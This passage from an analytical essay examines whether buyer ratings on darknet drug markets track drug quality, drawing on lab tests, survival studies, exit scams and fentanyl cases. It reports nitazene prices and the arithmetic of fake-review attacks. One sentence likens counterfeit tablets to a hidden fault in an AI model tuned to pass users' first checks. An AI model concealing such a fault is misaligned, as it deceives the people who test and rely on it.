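| LSD | 402 / 1,415 | 1.75 (1.13–2.72) | 1.31 (1.00–1.71) | no difference reported |
| Amphetamine | 414 / 6,409 | no difference | 1.54 (1.25–1.90) | lower |
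| Methamphetamine | 35 / 258 | no difference | no difference reported | higher |

The odds ratio of 3.65 for cocaine can reflect a small difference in percentage points. If 95% of street samples contain some cocaine, the odds are 19 to 1. Multiplying by 3.65 gives about 69 to 1, or 98.6%, so the darknet's advantage would be under four percentage points. The test was also easy to pass, because any amount of the expected drug counted as a match. The researchers did not weight adulterants by danger, so a small amount of caffeine counted the same as an opioid.

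The amphetamine results are difficult to explain if ratings improve drug quality. Samples sold as amphetamine on darknet markets were weaker than those sold on the street, more likely to contain adulterants, and no more likely to contain any amphetamine. Their buyers had the same kinds of markets, reviews and escrow as people who bought cocaine on the darknet.

Earlier Dutch data showed less difference between drugs bought online and offline. *Purity, adulteration and price of drugs bought on-line versus off-line* (Van der Gouwe, Brunt and colleagues, 2017) compared 928 online purchases with more than 31,000 offline ones from 2013 to early 2016. Purity and adulteration were similar for most drugs. MDMA powder was less pure online (45% against 61%), the reverse of what Coney and colleagues found for later years. However, The Outline noted that the 928 include purchases from ordinary web shops,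 so the study doesn't test darknet markets alone.

Online buyers in the Dutch data mostly paid more, by 10% to 23% for various drugs. Shapiro's theory would predict such a premium if customers were paying sellers to stay honest. *Will growth in cryptomarket drug buying increase the harms of illicit drugs?* (Aldridge, Stevens and Barratt, 2018) lists other explanations: the market's commission, postage and disguised packaging, and the parcels that customs officers intercept.

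### Who chose the samples

No researcher has tested a random sample of darknet drugs. Most of the samples came from people who were willing to post an illegal drug to a laboratory, sometimes abroad and for a fee. Some of these people probably also choose their sellers carefully, which would make the market look better than it is. Others send in a drug because it made them ill, and a few may be dealers who want a result to advertise. Energy Control checked the two markets' forums every week for sellers who advertised with its results and found none, though it knew of three groups of users who had pooled money to test drugs and publish the results. Links to the service also spread to other websites, so some of the 219 samples may not have come from darknet markets.

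Police purchases avoid that problem, but they may not represent the market. The Australian officers chose sellers for operational reasons that they did not share with the researchers. American agents made more than 100 undercover purchases on Silk Road, and the criminal complaint against its founder stated that the samples had "typically shown high purity levels", according to the Daily Dot. The agents had no obvious reason to exaggerate the drugs' purity, but they were collecting evidence for a prosecution rather than estimating an average, and "typically" and "high" are hard to compare with other test results.

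Coney and colleagues reduce the selection problem by comparing two groups who used the same testing services. The bias roughly cancels if worried customers are overrepresented equally in both groups, but not if darknet buyers test out of habit and street buyers test out of suspicion. The poster adds that a few dominant sellers may account for much of the darknet supply. In that case, the 543 cocaine samples contain less information than independent samples would, and the confidence intervals are too narrow.

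The comparison also depends on where the street drugs come from. Monica Barratt, who worked on both the police study and the large comparison, points out in Filter's *Safer Drug Supply on the Dark Web?* that much of the world's MDMA comes from the Netherlands, as did many of the offline samples. She would expect a comparison in the United States or Australia to look "quite different", because street drugs there contain more adulterants. The same darknet drugs could therefore test better than street drugs in Melbourne but worse than those in Amsterdam.

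### How much credit ratings deserve

None of these researchers assigned ratings to sellers at random, or even compared drugs from well-rated and badly rated sellers on the same market. Their evidence about ratings is therefore indirect, and other features of darknet trade could have produced the same results.

The main rival explanation is that the supply chains are shorter. Every dealer between the importer and the user can dilute the product. A customer who can use the website to order from somebody close to the importer skips several of those dealers, and would receive purer cocaine even if nobody left a review.

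However, there is little sign that the supply chains are short. Rhumorbarbe and colleagues compared the minor ingredients of the Swiss cocaine, which vary with how it was made, and found links to cocaine that police had seized in western Switzerland. At least some of the online supply therefore seems to have shared a source with the local trade. In *Platform Criminalism*, Dittus, Wright and Graham (2017) place darknet markets at the "last mile" of the supply chain, the stretch that ends at the customer. Aldridge and colleagues describe the markets as "anchored" in offline supply, which limits what any seller can do about quality, since bad reviews can't make sellers remove what was already in the shipment. The levamisole results are consistent with this, because it turned up in darknet cocaine about as often as in cocaine elsewhere in the world.

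If darknet sellers buy from the same wholesalers as street dealers, the purer cocaine suggests that they add less to it themselves. Fear of bad reviews may well be the reason, but the amphetamine results show that whatever restrains them doesn't work for every drug. The Netherlands produces a great deal of amphetamine, so offline buyers' proximity to the producers might explain those results. But it also produces a great deal of MDMA, and darknet MDMA powder was still stronger and cleaner than the offline kind, so neither fear of reviews nor proximity explains the results for both drugs.

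The comparison with street drugs also doesn't isolate the effect of reputation, because street dealers can have reputations too. Aldridge and colleagues note that a dealer who sells only to people he knows may depend on repeat customers as much as any darknet seller does, and they ask researchers to separate such dealers from those who sell to strangers. If most of the offline samples came from regular dealers, Coney and colleagues compared public ratings with private acquaintance, and the benefit of having any reputation at all could be larger than their figures suggest. Sellers and buyers also use testing services, and a seller who expects customers to test the drugs is responding partly to that prospect rather than to reputation alone.

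Ratings probably help explain why buyers on darknet markets usually receive the drug they ordered. Popular drugs were correctly identified by the seller about nine times in ten, and three of them more often than on the street. Weights were also mostly accurate. Buyers can judge both identity and weight for themselves, but the tests don't show how much ratings contributed. There is little sign that ratings help with the strength of a particular batch. In the one case where a laboratory result and a full record of ratings exist for the same seller, the seller had an excellent score, but the heroin contained a fentanyl-type drug.

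In a better test, researchers with legal permission could buy the same drug in the same week from sellers with high and low ratings and have a chemist analyze the packets without knowing the sellers' ratings. Low-rated sellers would be hard to find, though. Aldridge and colleagues report that most sellers had a perfect score.

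## What darknet ratings predict about sellers

Chemists have tested a few thousand samples of darknet drugs, but darknet customers have left millions of ratings. Researchers collect the ratings by copying the markets' public pages at intervals, which also lets them track how long well-rated and badly rated sellers stayed in business, how much they sold and what they charged. These outcomes matter because ratings can keep sellers honest only if a bad rating hurts the seller's business.

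### How long sellers last

The broadest evidence comes from *Does Online Anonymous Market Vendor Reputation Matter?* (Cuevas and Christin, 2024), which uses records of about 16,000 seller accounts and four million pieces of feedback from eight markets that operated between 2011 and 2023. Cuevas and Christin counted a seller as having left in the week of its last visible sale, unless that sale fell in the market's final two weeks.

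They then fitted a Cox regression, which estimates how much a characteristic changes the rate at which sellers leave, expressed as a hazard ratio. A ratio of 0.50 for one extra star means that, at any given time, sellers whose average rating is one star higher leave at half the rate of otherwise similar sellers. The regression compared sellers with others in the same quarter of their market by revenue, and adjusted for the type of goods they mainly sold and whether the same seller name appeared on another market.

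| Market | Seller accounts | Hazard ratio, one more star | Hazard ratio, name also on another market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silk Road | 2,336 | 0.50 | – |
| Pandora | 459 | 0.69* | 0.85* |
| Silk Road 2.0 | 1,202 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Agora | 1,961 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Evolution | 2,352 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| AlphaBay | 6,101 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Hansa | 1,309 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Nemesis | 372 | 0.36 | 1.32* |

*\* Not statistically significant.*

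An extra star was therefore associated with a 31% to 64% lower rate of sellers leaving, and the association was significant in every market except Pandora. The results are consistent for markets that were up to ten years apart.

But a whole star is a very large difference on these markets. Eschenbaum and Liebert found that the average ratings of new and established sellers on Agora differed by only two or three points on a 100-point scale, or about a tenth of a star. At Agora's hazard ratio of 0.61 per star, sellers rated a tenth of a star higher leave at a rate only 5% lower (0.61^0.1 ≈ 0.95).

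The direction of causation is also unclear. The average includes every rating a seller received, up to the last week. A seller who stops shipping but keeps taking orders before leaving will collect one-star reviews, and leaving will have caused the low average. Cuevas and Christin acknowledge that the regression uses the market's whole history, which no buyer has at the time of a purchase.

They therefore also tried to predict departures in advance. Each week, they gave a statistical model the data so far on each seller's sales, ratings and listings. They used it to sort sellers into those who would leave within a month, those who would leave in one to three months, and those who would stay longer. The model did this poorly, partly because few sellers leave in any one month. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its warnings that were right with the share of departures it caught, was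 below 0.25 out of a possible 1 for both groups of leavers.

The model was more useful for ranking sellers by risk. Cuevas and Christin compared the fifth of sellers that the model rated likeliest to leave soon with the fifth that had the lowest average ratings, and with a random fifth. The sellers picked by the model left soonest in all eight markets. The lowest-rated sellers mostly left only slightly sooner than the random ones. The model was trained on data from the same eight markets, which may slightly overstate its performance, but this doesn't affect the weak result for ratings. A buyer who avoided the worst-rated fifth of sellers would have gained little protection against a seller disappearing in the next few weeks.

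### Early sales and later revenue

Ratings were even less useful for predicting which sellers would become rich. Cuevas and Christin trained a second model to predict which revenue quartile a seller would end up in. They trained it on seven markets and tested it on the eighth, repeating this until they had tested it on every market. The model was right about 65% of the time on average, compared with 25% for guessing.

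They then withheld different kinds of information from the model. Without the ratings and other feedback data, accuracy dropped by less than one percentage point. Without revenue so far, it dropped by 16 points on average, and without either, by 27. The larger drop without either may not mean that the ratings themselves are useful, because the feedback data also included the number of reviews, which closely tracks sales. A model without revenue data can probably estimate much of it from the review count.

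Sellers who earned a lot early usually kept doing so, and their star ratings added almost nothing to forecasts of their later earnings. Cuevas and Christin suggest that criminal businesses are hard to expand, so the few sellers who manage it early tend to stay ahead. They also point out that a long sales record is hard to fake, which may be why buyers find it reassuring.

### Why almost everyone has five stars

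Ratings predict so little partly because they hardly vary. Christin (2012), in *Traveling the Silk Road*, collected 184,804 ratings from the first large market over about six months. Of these, 96.5% were five stars and 1.4% were one or two stars. On a later market, Silk Road 3.1, about 91% of transactions in 2017 and early 2018 received five stars, according to Holtkamp, Duxbury and Haynie (2025), in *The Risk Creates the Reward*. For AlphaBay, Taylor (2026), in *Rain Drop, Drop Top, Putting These Pounds in Your Mailbox*, counted listings rather than individual ratings. The share with a perfect rating ranged from 71% for dissociatives such as ketamine to 91% for goods bought with stolen card details, and was 82% for opioids, where a mistake is most likely to kill.

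An example shows how much information this loses. Suppose one seller botches 1% of orders and another botches 3%, and customers give botched orders one star and all others five. In the long run, the sellers will average 4.96 and 4.88 stars. After 50 ratings, the better seller has a 61% chance of having only five-star ratings, and the worse seller has a 22% chance. If half of the customers with botched orders give five stars anyway, the worse seller's chance rises to 47%.

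High scores may partly reflect good service, but they are also common because badly rated sellers tend to leave. Eschenbaum and Liebert found few sellers with low ratings still trading on Agora after 100 days. The system's designers intended this, but it means that ratings do little to help later buyers distinguish between the remaining sellers.

High scores also have less reassuring causes. Christin warned against reading too much into the Silk Road figures, because more than 99% of feedback in an earlier study of eBay was also positive, and because buyers could not rate deals made outside the escrow system, where Christin suspected most scams took place. On AlphaBay, Taylor reports, sellers could remove negative ratings but not positive ones. Darknet sellers also know their customers' postal addresses, which gives buyers a good reason not to anger them with negative ratings.

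Even on eBay, where the stakes are lower, buyers may keep quiet because they fear retaliation or feel bad about criticising someone, according to Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) in *Learning from Online Ratings*. They found that after a well-rated seller received a negative rating, other buyers became more likely to leave a rating, especially if their own experience had been bad. Some unhappy customers apparently wait for another person to complain first, so a perfect record could conceal several of them.

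### Complaints and false reviews

Buyers also discuss sellers on forums, where they have room to explain what went wrong. To find out whether these discussions matter, Cuevas and Christin searched two Reddit forums for mentions of sellers on Hansa. One person read about 13,000 comments, and a second checked a tenth of the material. The two agreed only moderately, since it is often hard to tell whom a comment is about or whether it is a compliment. Cuevas and Christin ended with 843 positive comments and 263 negative ones.

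Sellers with a positive mention left the market at a 30% lower rate. Sellers with a negative mention, unexpectedly, also left at a lower rate, by 20%, but this effect was not statistically significant. It could easily be chance, or busy sellers may attract more comments of every kind. Cuevas and Christin also noticed that other customers often disputed complaints, so a newcomer reading the thread might not know whom to believe. The coding recorded only whether a comment was favourable, so a complaint about squashed cannabis buds counted the same as a warning about an overdose. The result therefore doesn't show that buyers ignore serious warnings.

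If bad reviews on the market itself drive sellers out, somebody could use false ones to get rid of a seller. Cuevas and Christin worked out what this would cost the police, using one of the largest sellers on Nemesis as an example. The seller had 742 reviews averaging 4.99 stars, and the cheapest item cost $9. The attacker buys that item F times and leaves one star each time. The new average is then

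(4.99 × 742 + 1 × F) / (742 + F)

For the average to fall by one star, this has to equal 3.99. Solving for F gives 742 / 2.99, or about 248 reviews, at a cost of roughly $2,230. The paper's figures of 254 reviews and $2,286 contain a small error.

Cuevas and Christin also make a more important mistake. They give 64% as the increase in a seller's rate of leaving after losing a star, but 64% is the reduction associated with gaining a star on Nemesis. Losing a star means dividing the rate by the hazard ratio of 0.36, which makes it about 2.8 times as high. Under the paper's own model, the attack would be a little cheaper and much more powerful than they thought.

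The attack might not work in practice. The calculation assumes that a low average causes sellers to leave, but the low average may partly result from their leaving. Customers might also notice 248 one-star reviews of the cheapest item on the page, and the seller would receive most of the money the attacker spends. New sellers are much easier targets. For a seller with 50 reviews and the same average, 17 false reviews costing about $150 would be enough, so an established seller could afford to sabotage an honest new rival.

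The same arithmetic weakens genuine warnings. If ten customers of the seller with 742 reviews received a contaminated batch and gave it one star, the average would fall from 4.99 to 4.94. A buyer would have to read the comments to learn about the contamination. On Silk Road 3.1, about 70% of reviews had no text, according to Holtkamp and colleagues. Its listings showed only six reviews per page, newest first.

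### What a good rating is worth

In Shapiro's model, buyers pay a premium to sellers with a good reputation, and several researchers have looked for this premium on darknet markets. Przepiorka, Norbutas and Corten (2017), in *Order without Law*, found that better-rated sellers charged more and sold faster than sellers with bad ratings or none. *Reputation in the Internet Black Market* reached a similarly favourable view of reputation for cannabis. Janetos and Tilly (2017), in *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs*, put the price difference between established sellers with high and low ratings at 20%. Taylor found that perfectly rated sellers on AlphaBay charged more in nearly every category, including goods other than drugs. Taylor's data didn't identify sellers, though, so a seller with many listings counts many times, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

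Holtkamp and colleagues found no overall price premium for better ratings in 10,465 sales by 82 sellers on Silk Road 3.1. Sellers' prices did not rise after their own share of five-star ratings had risen, and more favourable written reviews made no difference either. The researchers also cite a meta-analysis by Jiao, Przepiorka and Buskens of studies of legal and illegal online markets. Good ratings had a positive effect on price overall, but the effect was absent or negative in about 41% of those studies.

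A simple comparison of ratings and prices may understate how much a good rating raises a seller's prices. In Eschenbaum and Liebert's data, a rating 1% higher went with a price only 0.006% higher. But customers who pay more may expect more and rate more harshly, which would hide the benefit of a good rating. Eschenbaum and Liebert avoided this problem by using the collapse of the Evolution market, which reset sellers' ratings for a reason unrelated to their prices. They estimated that a 1% higher rating raises the price by about 1%, though the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 2%.

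The premium may also depend on the product. Holtkamp and colleagues found that ratings were more strongly associated with price for drugs such as cocaine, which have no legitimate manufacturer, than for prescription medicines such as oxycodone tablets. When a seller's share of five-star ratings was ten percentage points higher, prices of non-prescription drugs were about 7% higher relative to those of prescription drugs. Their explanation is that buyers of a branded tablet rely less on ratings because they can compare the markings and packaging in the seller's photographs with the real thing.

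If that is right, buyers on an unregulated market still got some of their confidence from regulation, because a licensed company had supposedly made the tablets. This confidence can be misplaced, since the Test4Pay samples sold as alprazolam, a prescription sedative, often contained something else instead.

A good reputation also gets sellers better terms. Established sellers on Silk Road could ask customers to release payment before the parcel arrived, which left the customers with little recourse. Christin found 20,884 pieces of feedback that mentioned this practice. Only 342 of them (1.6%) were one- or two-star ratings, barely more than the 1.4% for all feedback, so sellers mostly don't seem to have abused this. But some of these customers may have left their rating when they paid and never changed it.

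Norbutas, Ruiter and Corten (2020), in *Believe it when you see it*, studied 10,234 purchases on the Abraxas market and reconstructed which sellers each buyer could have chosen. Buyers mainly returned to sellers who had served them well. Other people's ratings had a weaker effect and mattered more for first-time buyers. After a bad experience, buyers tended to leave the market rather than retaliate against the seller. A seller's success therefore reflects repeat business as well as public ratings, and studies of prices and sales can't always separate the two.

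### Taking a reputation to the next market

Darknet markets rarely last longer than a year, so a reputation that disappeared with the market would give sellers little reason to behave well in its final months. In *Reputation transferability across contexts*, Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter (2020) followed more than 7,500 seller accounts across Abraxas, Agora and AlphaBay over three years. Sellers who move to a new market can prove they are the same seller by reusing their encryption key. Those who did so were mostly successful sellers with high ratings, and they had an advantage on the new market over sellers who arrived without a history.

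The hazard ratios in the last column of the table fit this. In five of the seven markets with figures, sellers whose names also appeared elsewhere left at a rate 32% to 41% lower than other sellers. Customers evidently remember these sellers too. *Contribution to the harm assessment of darknet markets* (2024), a study of reviews on the market Dark0de Reborn, quotes a customer who praised a seller as reliable "from many previous sites".

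Reputation seems to be partly portable. The price cuts that Evolution's sellers made after they moved to Agora are consistent with this, because a seller can be worse off than before a move and still better off than a newcomer. Eschenbaum and Liebert compared Evolution's sellers with their own earlier position, while Norbutas, Corten and Ruiter compared migrants with complete newcomers.

Portable reputations strengthen the incentive to be honest, because sellers no longer lose their whole reputation when a market closes. They do much less to punish cheats, who can abandon their old keys and leave their bad reputations behind.

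### What buyers mean by quality

A five-star rating for a drug may have little to do with the drug's quality. The Dark0de Reborn study, *Contribution to the harm assessment of darknet markets*, used software to sort the words of 25,107 drug reviews from 2021 into four topics. About 52% of the text was about general satisfaction with the purchase, including the speed and discretion of the delivery, and another 20% was complaints about parcels that never came. The remaining 28% covered product quality and seller reliability.

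Potential customers also ranked delivery first in *Ranking Trust Factors Affecting Risk Perception in Illicit Drug Purchase*, a large Hungarian survey on what would make them trust a darknet purchase. The respondents weren't users of these markets, so their answers may partly reflect experience with ordinary online shopping.

Potency and purity are extremely important to drug buyers, according to Bancroft and Reid (2016) and others cited in the Dark0de Reborn study. But reviewers in that study mostly judged quality by a drug's appearance, smell, taste and effect. A few had used a home test kit, including one who reported that some MDMA was of medium strength at best and had given two people bad headaches. *Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion* adds that "quality" means different things to different buyers, and that even independent drug checking can give people a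 false sense of security.

These methods can reveal the wrong drug or a very weak one, but not a small amount of an adulterant. If buyers become ill, they may not know whether to blame a contaminant, the dose or something else they took that night.

Some buyers expect far more of the ratings. In *Am I gonna get in trouble*, young men who had bought drugs on the darknet described customer reviews as built-in quality control. One compared the system to Amazon and expected other customers to say if a drug was "laced with something". Customers sometimes do, and some warned about the heroin seller whose contaminated product Energy Control tested, but that seller's average score hardly reflected their warnings.

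None of these studies of prices, sales and survival matched sellers' ratings to laboratory tests of their drugs. Cuevas and Christin instead assume that lasting success is "a good proxy for the vendor selling acceptable products", and conclude that ratings can help reduce harm in the long run. That assumption is reasonable for faults that customers notice. A seller who mails empty envelopes or inert powder will soon run out of customers, and driving such sellers out protects people's money and perhaps sometimes their health.

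The assumption fails when customers can't detect the fault or when they enjoy its effect, as some heroin buyers do. A seller of contaminated cocaine could have a high rating, loyal customers and a long career, and so count as a success on every measure in these studies.

The ratings may also omit the worst outcomes. A customer who dies of an overdose can't write a review, and if the market requires a score to close the transaction, that customer may already have given the seller five stars.

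## How darknet reputation systems failed

Court records and news reports describe darknet sellers and markets that kept good reputations until customers lost their money, and sellers whose reputations stayed good while customers died. These sources don't show how often this happened, because prosecutors and journalists choose the worst cases and don't cover orders that arrived as expected.

### Exit scams

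In early 2012, a Canadian seller called Tony76 became the most popular on Silk Road after three months on the site. O'Neill's *How the Deep Web's biggest 4/20 sale* reports that Tony76 sold everything from cannabis to heroin and had many positive reviews. For 20 April, an unofficial cannabis holiday, Tony76 announced a sale with discounts and prizes and accepted orders from outside North America for the first time. Tony76 also began requiring customers to pay before their parcels arrived, which left nothing in escrow. Tony76 said this was because dishonest buyers were claiming refunds for parcels they had received.

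Some customers objected, but others defended the seller whenever somebody complained about a late parcel. Within a week of the holiday, it was clear that nobody was receiving their orders from the sale. Tony76 logged in for the last time on 25 April, having taken at least $100,000 and perhaps $250,000. *Silk Road 1*, an essay on the market's economics, describes Tony76 as the market's largest scammer up to that point. Court documents accuse Silk Road's founder, Ross Ulbricht, of later ordering Tony76's murder, though the authorities never found a killing that matched.

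In terms of the honesty condition, customers were certain to discover this cheat, but that doesn't deter a seller who is leaving anyway. The gain also had no natural limit, because a seller who never intends to ship can accept any number of orders, whereas Klein and Leffler's cheating firms still have to produce something to sell. Foreign customers expected to wait weeks, so money kept coming in before they could tell a late parcel from a missing one. A seller who needed only three months to reach the top could also hope to do it again. Eschenbaum and Liebert estimated that starting over cost the average seller about $4,800. A top seller would have lost more, but Tony76 took at least 20 times the average seller's loss.

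Escrow protects customers from sellers like Tony76 by giving the money to the market's operators, who can then steal it. Motherboard reported that the market Evolution had attracted customers by promising that its escrow would reduce fraud. In March 2015, its operators, known as Verto and Kimble, delayed sellers' withdrawals, blamed a rush of requests and promised to fix the problem within a day. The market and its forum then went offline, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2015). Some sellers put the loss at more than $12 million, but the true figure is hard to know, according to a Washington Post article excerpted by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society.

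For a rough estimate of the incentive to steal, suppose a market charges 5% commission and holds each payment for two weeks. At any moment, it holds two weeks' sales, which equals 40 weeks' commission (2 / 0.05). Operators who expect to be in business for less than 40 weeks therefore earn more by stealing the payments it holds, whatever the market's size. Few darknet markets last much longer than that.

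The figures for Incognito, a market that did charge 5%, are similar. It sold more than $105 million worth of drugs between October 2020 and March 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *"Incognito Market" Owner Sentenced To 30 Years*. Its operator, Rui-Siang Lin, then closed it and kept at least $1 million of users' deposits, equal to about eight months of average commission. He also threatened to publish the order histories of buyers and sellers who didn't pay him. No rating could punish an operator who had already left, though a court eventually sentenced Lin to 30 years in prison.

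A market operator's incentive to stay honest can weaken within weeks, as seems to have happened at Abacus in 2025. In June of that year, police seized a rival market, Archetyp, and many of its users moved to Abacus. *Abacus Market Conducts Likely Exit Scam*, by the cryptocurrency-tracing company TRM Labs, reports that Abacus had its best month ever, with $6.3 million in sales. Its operators now held more of their users' money and had more reason to expect arrest, so they had more to gain from cheating and less to expect from future business. In late June, users began having trouble withdrawing funds, and by early July Abacus was gone.

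Abacus's users quickly became suspicious, and average daily deposits dropped from $230,000 to $13,000 after 27 June. Their distrust kept most new money from the operators but did not protect the money customers had already deposited.

TRM Labs calls this only a "likely" exit scam, because police sometimes take over a market secretly and announce it months later. Even specialists can disagree about who closed a market. TRM Labs says police seized Incognito, whereas the U.S. Department of Justice says Lin closed it. Some operators also close their markets voluntarily without stealing, even when theft would be profitable, as happened with Agora, ASAP Market and White House Market.

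### Fentanyl tablets with good reviews

Aaron Shamo, working from Utah, ran a shop called Pharma-Master on AlphaBay. He bought fentanyl from China and had it pressed into tablets that looked like oxycodone, a prescription painkiller. A government analyst saved 366 pages of the shop's customer feedback, which was overwhelmingly positive, according to the appeal court's opinion in *United States of America v. Aaron Michael Shamo* (Hartz, 2022). The analyst counted 458,946 tablets in 3,491 transactions but didn't verify that the orders had arrived or what was in them.

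Some customers must have known about the fentanyl. At least one product description in the feedback named it, and prosecutors told the jury that customers were praising the tablets for containing it as advertised. The Utah Attorney General (2020) nevertheless called the customers "unsuspecting buyers". Prosecutors were more careful, acknowledging in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States' Sentencing Memorandum* (2020) that nobody will ever fully know what share of customers knew.

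Even customers who had read the word "fentanyl" couldn't tell how much a tablet contained. Shamo testified that he started with a very low dose and raised it by experiment to about a milligram per tablet. One of his partners sometimes pressed tens of thousands of tablets a week, and any that accidentally contained double the intended amount could be fatal, since two milligrams would probably kill. Good reviews of earlier tablets were therefore very weak evidence that the next one was safe.

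Many reviewers probably didn't take most of the tablets they reviewed. The average transaction was for 131 tablets, and some orders were for thousands, which suggests much of the feedback came from resellers. A reseller can truthfully report fast delivery and happy customers. The people who buy from the reseller never see the shop's page and can't rate it. The memorandum describes two friends who each snorted some of a tablet from a local source supplied by Shamo, and one of them died.

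Prosecutors listed ninety customers or other users who had died, but the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged that in many cases the tablets were not the direct cause. Some of the ninety had ordered only Shamo's imitation Xanax, and some died more than a year after their last known order. The jury convicted Shamo on 12 counts, one of which carried a mandatory life sentence, but couldn't agree on the single charge of causing a death.

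The cases that prosecutors considered clearest show how a death can go unrecorded in the ratings. One customer died 11 days after the tablets arrived, which was enough time to leave a five-star rating first. Another, apparently satisfied enough to reorder, had ordered sixty tablets in all and died ten days after ordering the last twenty. An Associated Press report in Newsday describes a man who, according to his family and the authorities, died after taking a single tablet from the shop, though Shamo's lawyers dispute the link. A customer who dies from the first tablet cannot leave a review. Investigators also found no feedback for about a third of Shamo's sales.

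A drug can kill a satisfied customer even when it is exactly what the seller advertised. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government Sentencing Submission* (2015) in the case against Ulbricht links six deaths to Silk Road. One was a 25-year-old in Boston who had searched the web for "can you trust seller reviews on silk road" before ordering heroin. When it arrived, he thanked the seller for a flawless order and promised to return. He died within a week. When another customer asked about the quality of some heroin, the seller, who had earlier admitted to not using heroin, replied that there had been "no complaints". Investigators reported no contaminant in either case, so both sellers may have supplied what they advertised.

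Ulbricht's lawyers disputed the cause of at least one of the six deaths. TalkingDrugs' *Can Dark Net Drug Markets Reduce Drug Use Risk?* reports that Fernando Caudevilla, who gave Silk Road's users medical advice, believed the market had caused none.

Some counterfeiters imitate whatever buyers can check. FDA Law Blog's *Sixth Circuit Affirms Steep Sentence in FDC Act Counterfeiting Case* (2026) describes a darknet seller named Wala, whose tablets copied the markings of generic alprazolam but contained other drugs of the same family, mixed to reproduce its effect. A customer could examine a tablet, take it, feel the expected effect and write an honest review that was wrong. Somebody hiding a fault in an AI model would have the same reason to make it perform well on whatever users are likely to try first.

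### Nitazenes

Nitazenes, a newer group of synthetic opioids, add to the danger. Chemists developed them as painkillers, but they were too risky for medical use. Some appear to be about as potent as fentanyl and others more so, though data on humans are limited. *Price of Nitazenes for Sale on Cryptomarkets and Surface Web Shops* (Man, Barratt and colleagues, 2026) found them on 29 of the 34 darknet markets monitored between October 2021 and September 2024.

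These listings named the drug openly. Isotonitazene, one of the most common, had a median price of $80 a gram. Across all nitazenes, the median price fell from $124 for a single gram to $16.50 a gram for a kilogram. Anyone who orders a kilogram of such a potent drug presumably plans to resell it or mix it into something else.

A buyer can accurately give a seller five stars for sending genuine isotonitazene. But Man and colleagues cite emerging evidence that hospital admissions and deaths are partly due to people unknowingly taking nitazenes, either in place of other drugs or mixed into them. Reliable ratings could even make this worse by helping people who adulterate drugs find a dependable supplier.

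### Invented praise and settled complaints

Sellers can also fake good ratings by secretly buying from their own shops. On markets where only buyers can leave reviews, each false complaint requires a purchase, which cost the attacker in Cuevas and Christin's example $9. But a seller who buys from their own shop gets the money back, minus the market's commission. At a 5% commission, a false five-star review of a $9 item costs 45 cents, and the seller doesn't have to ship anything.

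At that price, a newcomer could quickly buy a record that takes an honest seller months to build. Some markets, including Incognito, charged sellers to join. A joining fee makes it more expensive to start again under a new name, but doesn't affect the price of good reviews.

Nobody knows how many darknet reviews are fake, since a good fake looks like a real one. Tony76, a seller, may not have needed fake reviews. O'Neill describes about a dozen buyers defending the seller for every negative review, and they may all have been sincere.

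A seller can also deal with complaints before they become public. Tony76 gave partial refunds for delayed parcels, which is fair to the customers who got them. But if a refund persuades a customer not to leave a bad rating, the next customer sees no sign of trouble. Buyers can also threaten to leave a bad rating to get a refund they don't deserve. Tony76 reported receiving false refund claims and complained that sellers had no way to rate buyers, but this account may not be reliable because Tony76 was preparing to rob thousands of customers.

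There is little direct evidence that sellers forced customers to settle before rating, though knowing customers' addresses gave sellers some leverage. *Potential Influences of the Darknet on Illicit Drug Diffusion* warns that darknet markets gave sellers new opportunities for coercion, even as they reduced other violence in the drug trade. An easier option on some markets was to remove negative ratings. Taylor found that sellers on AlphaBay could do this, although Nautilus' *How Darknet Sellers Build Trust* (2017), an excerpt from a book by Rachel Botsman, states that nobody can delete darknet feedback.

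### What markets added to ratings

Markets had several other protections, some of them against the theft of escrow money. Evolution offered a form of escrow in which the buyer, the seller and the market each hold a digital key. Releasing the payment takes any two of the three keys, so the operators can't take the money on their own. If all goes well, the buyer and seller release it together. In a dispute, the market's staff side with one of them.

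Too few of Evolution's customers used this option for it to prevent the theft. Nicholas Weaver, a computer security researcher, suggested two reasons in a comment below the KrebsOnSecurity article. Bitcoin was already awkward to use, and extra keys made it harder. The arrangement also recorded a direct link between buyer and seller on Bitcoin's public ledger, so police who identified one of them could trace the other. Customers had to choose between protection from the operators and protection from the police. Abacus supported payments with multiple keys as well, but it also held deposits centrally.

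Dispute staff could help when a parcel never came, but they were less useful when a customer complained about its contents, because they had no sample to examine and only the customer's word against the seller's. Escrow and dispute resolution, like ratings, mainly deal with faults that customers can already see.

Some markets banned fentanyl. A ban is easy to apply to listings that name the drug, as at least one of Shamo's did, but the more dangerous listings don't name it. In January 2022, by contrast, Lin announced that sellers on Incognito could offer opiates. That September, a 27-year-old from Arkansas died after taking supposed oxycodone from the market that contained fentanyl. In November 2023, an undercover agent received "oxycodone" from Incognito that also turned out to be fentanyl. A ban on fentanyl wouldn't have caught either listing unless somebody had tested the tablets. It might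 even have encouraged sellers to stop mentioning fentanyl, leaving customers worse informed.

After complaints that sellers on Silk Road were passing off other chemicals as LSD, a group of users called the LSD Avengers bought batches from several sellers, tested them and posted the results as reviews on the sellers' pages. This was the closest any of these measures came to an official inspection, because the testers chose what to buy and didn't need the seller's consent. Ulbricht also paid Caudevilla $500 a week to advise users, and Caudevilla helped set up a service that tested samples they sent in, according to TalkingDrugs.

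A later website, DarkNet Market Avengers, published laboratory results with the sellers' names. Nautilus explains that users chose the samples and sent them to Energy Control, though it also calls this "random testing". A seller whose customers sent nothing in would never be tested.

These volunteers did the independent checking that regulators do in legal markets, and forum moderators could expel a seller caught cheating. But nobody could make a seller stop producing a dangerous tablet or hand over the rest of the batch. A forum warning reached only its readers, who would rarely include a reseller's customers.

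### Reputation or private regulation

Botsman argues that reputation deserves the credit, and suggests that Silk Road's overwhelmingly positive ratings may simply reflect a market that worked well most of the time. In surveys cited in Nautilus, 60% to 65% of respondents said ratings were their motivation for using darknet markets. One buyer told Botsman that reading dozens of reviews was better than relying on a friend of a friend met in a bar.

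Defenders of reputation systems can also cite the LSD Avengers. The group couldn't fine or arrest anyone. A bad test result hurt a seller only because customers read it and bought elsewhere, so the testing arguably just gave the reputation system better information. TalkingDrugs concludes that such grassroots regulation seems to have removed the incentive to adulterate drugs, but concedes that anonymity makes its success hard to measure.

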